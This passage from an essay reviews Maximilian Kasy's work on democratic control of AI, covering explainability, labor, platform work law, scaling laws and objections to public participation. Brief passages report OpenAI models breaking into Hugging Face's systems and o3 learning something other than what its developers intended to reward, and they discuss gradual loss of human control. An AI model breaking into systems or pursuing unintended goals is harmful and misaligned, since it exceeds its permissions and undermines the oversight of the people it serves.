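Kasy thinks there is no single answer to why a loan application was rejected, and quotes Tolstoy on whether an apple falls because of gravity, because its stalk withers or because a boy under the tree wants to eat it. The applicant can ask a clearer question, such as what the program would have decided if her income had been €3,000 higher. Anyone with access to the rule h can answer this by changing her income in X and running h again. A human loan officer can't reliably say how they would have decided a hypothetical application, so automated decisions are easier to explain in this respect. With thousands of features, there are too many such questions to go through, and one proposal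 is to give a simple approximation of how the program treats similar applicants.

A public debate about how banks should lend needs a different kind of explanation. Kasy argues that voters mainly need to know what the program maximizes, which actions it can choose, what data it uses and how well it performs by its own measure. How it finds the maximum, which may be very hard to explain for a deep neural network, is secondary. In his 2022 slides, he had already proposed that companies be open about objectives and constraints rather than algorithms. He also asked there whether targeting advertisements was really the most socially useful application of AI, a question voters can discuss without knowing how the program predicts clicks.

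But two programs can match on all four points and treat people very differently. Suppose two bail programs, trained on the same data for the same objective, each make 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases. One spreads its mistakes across a city, while the other makes 90 of them about defendants from one neighborhood. Voters would need to know who bears the errors, which Kasy's welfare audits could show. The pneumonia program that learned to recognize hospitals is a harder case, because it scored well on its developers' data. Finding the fault takes tests in new hospitals or specialists who can examine how the program works, so the mechanics are not always secondary.

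### Work

Kasy regards the labor market as one of the main ways in which technology affects welfare. He writes out the production function that labor economists such as Acemoglu use:

Y = y(N₁, …, N_J, K₁, …, K_M, A)

Here Y is total output, each N is the number of workers of one type, each K is the amount of one type of capital, such as machines, and A now stands for technology. As in Acemoglu's model of AI, competition among employers sets the wage of each type j at its marginal product (the output that one more worker adds):

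w_j = ∂y/∂N_j

An economy with 100 identical workers and the production function 100 · √N, for example, produces 1,000 units. One more worker would add about 5 units, which is the wage. A technology that changes the function to 150 · √N raises output to 1,500 and the wage to 7.5. Another that changes it to 1,300 + 2N also raises output to 1,500, but cuts the wage to 2.

Economists have used this framework to explain rising wage inequality in the United States. In one account, technology kept increasing the demand for educated workers after the 1980s while their supply stalled. That pattern seems to have ended around 2000, and economists then turned to the automation of clerical and factory jobs in the middle of the income distribution. Kasy objects that the framework is flexible enough to fit many patterns after the fact and makes no sharp predictions. It also does not explain why firms adopt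 one technology rather than another.

He takes an example of such a choice from *Power and Progress* (2023), by Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson. Where strong unions bargain for a whole sector, a firm cannot cut wages or dismiss workers on its own, so it gains less from automation. Suppose a machine costs €100,000 and would replace five workers who earn €30,000 each. A firm that bought it would gain €50,000 if it could dismiss the workers, but lose €100,000 if it could not. In the second case, the firm would do better to spend €30,000 on tools and training that raise its workers' output by €60,000.

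Kasy concludes that workers need a say over what data their company collects and what its algorithms maximize. When these choices also affect people who work elsewhere, he wants the whole sector to make them. But in the union example, ordinary bargaining over pay and dismissals was enough to redirect the firm's technology. Kasy's proposal adds most on matters that such bargaining does not cover, such as how an app assigns deliveries or what it records about couriers.

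The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who work through apps. There are about 43 million of them in the EU, and companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire them, assign tasks, set pay and fire them, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The directive gives these workers rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions about their working conditions. It also supports their representatives' rights to information and consultation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Couriers can therefore challenge decisions and their representatives can comment on the system, but these rights don't give them a vote on what the algorithm maximizes.

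Even these rights do not yet exist in most of the EU. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska 2026) reported that all but four missed the deadline. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász 2026) lists the four as Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania. Simet and Bacciarelli had named the first three the day before the deadline. Germany's government had not presented a bill a month before the deadline, when *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher 2026) discussed German food delivery platforms' use of subcontracted labor. Subcontracting would be a problem for any scheme of worker control. If a subcontractor employs the couriers, having a say in their employer's decisions would not let them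 influence the platform's algorithm. Bronowicka and Kocher support requiring platforms to employ couriers directly.

### Missing institutional detail

The fairness proposal comes closest to something a regulator could use, because Kasy and Abebe set out the steps of an audit and the formula for each. They do not say who could force a company to hand over the data, or what would happen after a bad result. On privacy, Kasy asks for "legal environments and organizational structures" that allow collective control, but does not describe any. In the insurance example, a body representing all customers might approve data collection that harms the high-risk minority, while a body representing only high-risk customers might block research that would help everyone.

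In his proposal for workplaces, Kasy names two subjects for workers to decide on and says when a sector should decide them. He does not say whether workers would decide through a union, an elected works council or a vote of all staff, or who would settle a disagreement with management. His principle that affected people should have a say also covers customers and job seekers, who would have no seat in a body of current employees.

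## How the book and later writing expanded the argument

The University of Chicago Press published Kasy's book *The Means of Prediction* in October 2025. The book begins with a longer account of how machine learning works and has a chapter on each of the paper's five debates (value alignment, privacy, automation, fairness, and explainability). Kasy leaves out the equations because he wants to show that people without technical training can understand AI well enough to govern it.

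The book also covers more kinds of power. In the paper, those who set objectives were mostly companies seeking profit. In the book, Kasy writes that the owners of capital usually choose the objectives, but that in criminal justice, medicine or an autocrat's secret police, whoever has power there chooses. One of his examples is software that helped to select family homes for bombing in Gaza from 2023 on. His account of agents of change fits these cases less well, because boycotts and taxes work by making a harmful objective less profitable, and an army does not operate for profit. Courts, legislatures and elections would have to restrain the army instead, but an autocrat may control them.

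### Expertise, energy and enclosed data

In the book, Kasy adds technical expertise and energy to the paper's two means of prediction, data and computational infrastructure. The paper had already called for a basic public understanding of automated decisions as a condition for debate, while the book considers the expertise that companies need. According to Tao's (2026) summary in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, building a good model takes practical experience and trial and error as well as formal knowledge, which gives technical workers bargaining power. A company that owns its chips and data can still lose this expertise if its engineers resign. One engineer with ethical objections is easy to replace, but if a hundred leave together, the company may struggle to replace their knowledge.

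Energy gives leverage to people outside the industry, because every data center needs a site and a power supply. Kasy told the Stone Center that data centers also need very clean cooling water, and that some communities have lost drinking water to them. If a town's residents vote to keep a data center out for that reason, they make a collective decision about one of the means of prediction. But their vote does not determine what the computers should maximize, and the company can build elsewhere.

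Kasy compares the acquisition of data to enclosure, in which English landowners fenced off land that villagers had used in common. Marx called this kind of acquisition, outside ordinary market exchange, "primitive accumulation". Kasy sees a modern case in companies training language models on Wikipedia, news articles and much other text written by countless people.

The comparison is imperfect because copying an article leaves the original available, whereas a villager could no longer graze a cow on a fenced field. The parallel is closer when it comes to income. A translator whose published work helps to train a model still has her translations, but she may lose customers to the model. In Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's podcast episode *Not Inevitable*, Kasy says that controlling an asset brings both income and a say over its use, and that the book focuses on the second. A license fee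 could restore some of the translator's income without giving her any influence over what the model does.

The idea of enclosure also helps to show whether Kasy's case is specific to AI. His argument from self-determination would apply to drug companies too, since they decide which diseases to study with little public input. He could accept that, because he favors economic democracy in general. On his account, AI is unusual because the public supplied a main input without agreeing to it, and because data about some people affect others.

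### From scaling laws to concentrated control

To explain why so few companies control AI, Kasy's brief *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* uses a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimated in 2022. Kasy writes it out in his slides for the book:

L(N, D) = A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28 + L₀

L is the average loss when a language model predicts the next word of a text. N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of tokens the model learns from, and A and B are constants. The term with N is the error from using a model too simple to capture the patterns in language. The term with D is the error from overfitting a limited sample. L₀ is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

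Doubling the number of parameters, N, multiplies its term by 2^−0.34, a cut of about 21%. Doubling the amount of data, D, cuts its term by about 18%. To halve both terms, a company needs about 7.7 times the parameters and 12 times the data. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training steps, so if the steps increase in line with the data, halving both terms takes about 90 times the computation.

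Kasy argues that companies concluded from such laws that size, not clever algorithms, would decide who dominated the industry. Early experiments at OpenAI supported this, since details such as a network's depth or width seemed to matter much less than scale. OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion by February 2026 and spent much of it on computing. Universities and other non-commercial groups could not keep up.

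But the formula alone does not imply concentration. Suppose the three terms are 0.08, 0.16 and 1.70, for a loss of 1.94. A company that doubles both parameters and data lowers its loss to about 1.90, so diminishing returns leave a rival that stays at the old size with a loss only about 2% higher. For a few companies to dominate, either a small lead must attract most of the customers or a usable model must cost more than most organizations can pay.

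Kasy explains social networks and gig-work platforms separately. Their users stay because everyone else is there, and a platform can use this to make them accept surveillance. He calls these companies "artificial natural monopolies" because they deliberately prevent connections between platforms that would be technically easy. Telephone companies let customers call people on other networks, so callers can choose a provider freely. If social networks had to do the same, users who disliked one company's feed could leave without losing touch with their friends. That would reduce the owner's power without any collective decision about what the feed maximizes.

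### The forecast that data would run out

The formula also implies that more computing power cannot make up for missing data. In the example above, if D stays fixed, no increase in N can bring the loss below 1.86. Kasy wrote in the brief that companies had used up most of the available text. They had turned to lower-quality text, answers written or rated by people, mathematical and coding problems with known solutions, and more computation each time a user asks a question. He expected these measures to help somewhat but not to overcome the limit.

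The forecast now looks wrong for software work. Language models kept getting better at it after the brief came out, and by the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models were skilled enough to break into Hugging Face's systems.

Kasy's exception to the data limit helps explain why. A program that plays go against itself can produce as much data as its computing power allows, because the rules determine who won. A computer can also check whether code passes its tests, so a model can make many attempts and learn from the successful ones. Kasy mentions training on such problems but treats it as a stopgap. Also, L measures only how well a model predicts text, so we cannot infer from a limit on L how long a programming task the model can finish.

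Kasy's reasoning is more convincing where data can only come from real events. He points out that there has been only one aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis to learn from, and that reliable predictions from the human genome may need more genomes than there are living people. Computation also cannot reveal whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. Control over personal data therefore still matters for credit, hiring and bail. For language models, progress on tasks whose answers can be checked gives more power to the owners of computers, and a public that controlled only data would have less leverage than Kasy supposes.

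### The story of humans against machines

In a footnote to the paper, Kasy set aside the "singularity", the idea that an AI with human-level ability would improve itself explosively. He opens the book by attacking that idea and stories of war between humans and machines, and a new chapter treats them as "ideological obfuscation". According to his slides, an ideology presents one group's interests as everyone's, choices as necessities, and relations among people as technical matters. He applies this to four stories that each give the public a reason to leave decisions to the companies: that humans are in conflict with machines, that AI will improve itself without human choices, that only experts can understand it, and that China will build it if others hold back.

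When the Stone Center asked whether there was any chance of a machine like HAL or Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, Kasy answered, "I don't think so." He reasoned that AI is always about a number that a human picks. But a human also picks the number in Bostrom's paper-clip scenario, where the danger comes from a machine that pursues it too well. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 also give reason for doubt, because a model may learn something other than what its developers intended to reward. Companies may profit from talk of all-powerful AI, but that doesn't make the talk false, and over a thousand of their employees have cited the dangers in asking for ways to slow the industry down.

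Kasy is right that a story in which AI simply arrives leaves out the people who decide to build it. But concern about losing control does not depend on that story. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a loss of control without a machine rebellion. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces human work and judgment, they need people less, so people lose influence.

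This would weaken the agents of change Kasy relies on. A strike that costs a company €100,000 a day when its staff do all the work might cost only €10,000 once AI does nine tenths of it. Conflicts of interest and loss of control can then make each other worse. Competition gives every owner a reason to hand more decisions to AI, and once AI runs enough of the economy, even the owners may struggle to take them back.

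Kasy could reply that people still choose each step, and that a public with real power could refuse. He told the Stone Center that without democratic control he expects more concentrated power and wealth and less self-determination, which is close to the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear. That is a good reason to build democratic institutions early, while strikes and boycotts can still hurt companies, but it doesn't justify dismissing technical research on keeping AI under control, which any democratic body would also need.

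### Juries, delegated votes and disclosure

Kasy describes the institutions he has in mind more fully in the book than in the paper, though he does not offer a detailed blueprint. He says in the podcast that democratic control can grow piece by piece and need not mean state ownership. Parents could have a say through a school board, ten colleagues could decide how AI changes their jobs, and a platform's users could decide how it selects what appears in their feeds.

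Kasy would start with a law requiring anyone who runs an automated decision system to disclose its objective, much as companies publish financial accounts. This works for a program that maximizes clicks. For a language model, the brief describes the objective as a weighted combination of predicting text and earning high ratings from people. The public would learn little from this description unless the company also published the instructions it gives the raters.

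The next step would be a body with power to change the objective. One model is sortition, in which a lottery selects people who meet regularly, hear evidence and decide, as a jury does. Kasy cites Ireland, where about 100 people debated subjects such as abortion and same-sex marriage and recommended liberal reforms. Irish voters then made the final decisions on both in referendums, so the example is stronger evidence for using randomly selected groups to prepare decisions than for letting them make binding ones.

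The size of the group matters. If a tenth of an insurer's customers are at high risk of a disease, a random panel of 12 will include none of them 28% of the time, while a panel of 100 will almost certainly include some. Even on the larger panel, the high-risk members would be a small minority and would have to persuade the others.

Liquid democracy, Kasy's other suggestion, lets people vote on each question themselves or hand their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on again. A nurse with no time to study bail algorithms could delegate to a friend, who delegates to a criminologist. Delegation saves voters effort, but a criminologist who ends up with 51 of 100 votes can decide the question alone.

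Kasy's research on basic income and job guarantees is relevant to how people could win such rights. He says in the podcast that an unconditional fallback strengthens people's position even if they never use it, and that unions could regard a basic income as an unlimited, tax-funded strike fund. This partly explains the "threat points" that the paper mentioned but never defined, though it is still a sketch. Hauser (2026), in the article *Oxford-Ökonom* in the German magazine Surplus, praises the book's clear method but finds that it does not fully succeed as a critique of power.

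### Objections to democratic control

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2022) rejects the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues, among other things, that such participation duplicates existing government, uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

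Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, respond to the duplication objection, which claims that elections are enough, by arguing that a law always leaves important choices open. For example, a law requiring a watermark on AI-generated text would not settle whether companies may replace their translators with AI. This is a good answer, although a parliament could pass a second law about translators.

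The objection that participation takes too much time is harder to dismiss. If a city used 50 automated systems and each had a panel of 20 people who met on ten evenings, residents would give up 10,000 evenings. Poor people, whom such systems often affect most, would find it hardest to give up the time. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and asking them to govern systems rather than help design them. They accept that some people, such as those too ill to work, will need others to represent them. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes spending more on participation where the risks are higher, and counting the cost of harmful systems as well. Most algorithms would then probably have no panel.

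Another worry is that ordinary people lack expertise. *The urban right to AI* would let residents choose objectives, constraints and acceptable risks and leave the technical settings to experts, which is close to Kasy's position. A bolder reply is that large groups judge better than small ones. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and if everyone repeats one source, the majority is only as reliable as that source.

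*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) adds that the theorem could also apply to a panel of experts, and that it assumes a correct answer exists. Kasy can hardly make that assumption about welfare weights, since he denies that there is an objective way to choose them. Steingrüber and Baum think a better argument for democracy is that it may prevent some people from illegitimately coercing others through AI. They doubt that democracy would always do so, and lean toward combining expert judgment, public participation and safeguards against monopoly.

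Participation may also change nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman hold that being heard matters in itself, and cite a 2019 experiment in which groups could discuss and change how an algorithm divided goods. Participants judged the process fairer afterwards, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may have found the division already good. The result also shows why an organization might want to consult people without acting on what they say. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official documents from three American cases: a family screening tool in Allegheny County, Detroit's Project Green Light surveillance program, and Oakland's rules for community control of police surveillance. It concludes that agencies turned participation into meeting counts and compliance reports that did not threaten their authority, with a partial exception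 in Oakland. This supports Kasy's insistence on binding decisions, though official documents cannot show everything that influenced an agency.

Some people worry about what a majority could do with binding decisions. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley argues that some calls for "democratic" AI would impose one contested view of the good life, and that democracy should give people with different beliefs control and veto points. For social media, connected networks could let people choose among feeds with different objectives. A court must apply the same bail rule to everyone, so the majority in Kasy's proposal would need limits on what it may do to defendants.

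Tao objects that AI may damage the public debate on which democratic control depends. He thinks the book fits programs that predict and decide better than generative AI, which can fill public life with persuasive text, fake images and personalized misinformation before anyone votes on an objective. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* makes a similar criticism of proposals for outside democratic control. Kasy does discuss how feeds that promote outrage harm democracy, but he treats this mostly as a harm that better objectives would prevent, and less as an obstacle to choosing those objectives.

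The same technology might help citizens deliberate. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which cites Kasy on concentrated power, finds that parts of AI-assisted deliberation work in carefully designed settings but not yet reliably elsewhere. It favors systems that support discussion and leave the decisions to people. Even then, a citizens' council that used a chatbot to summarize its debates would depend on the objective the chatbot's owner had chosen.
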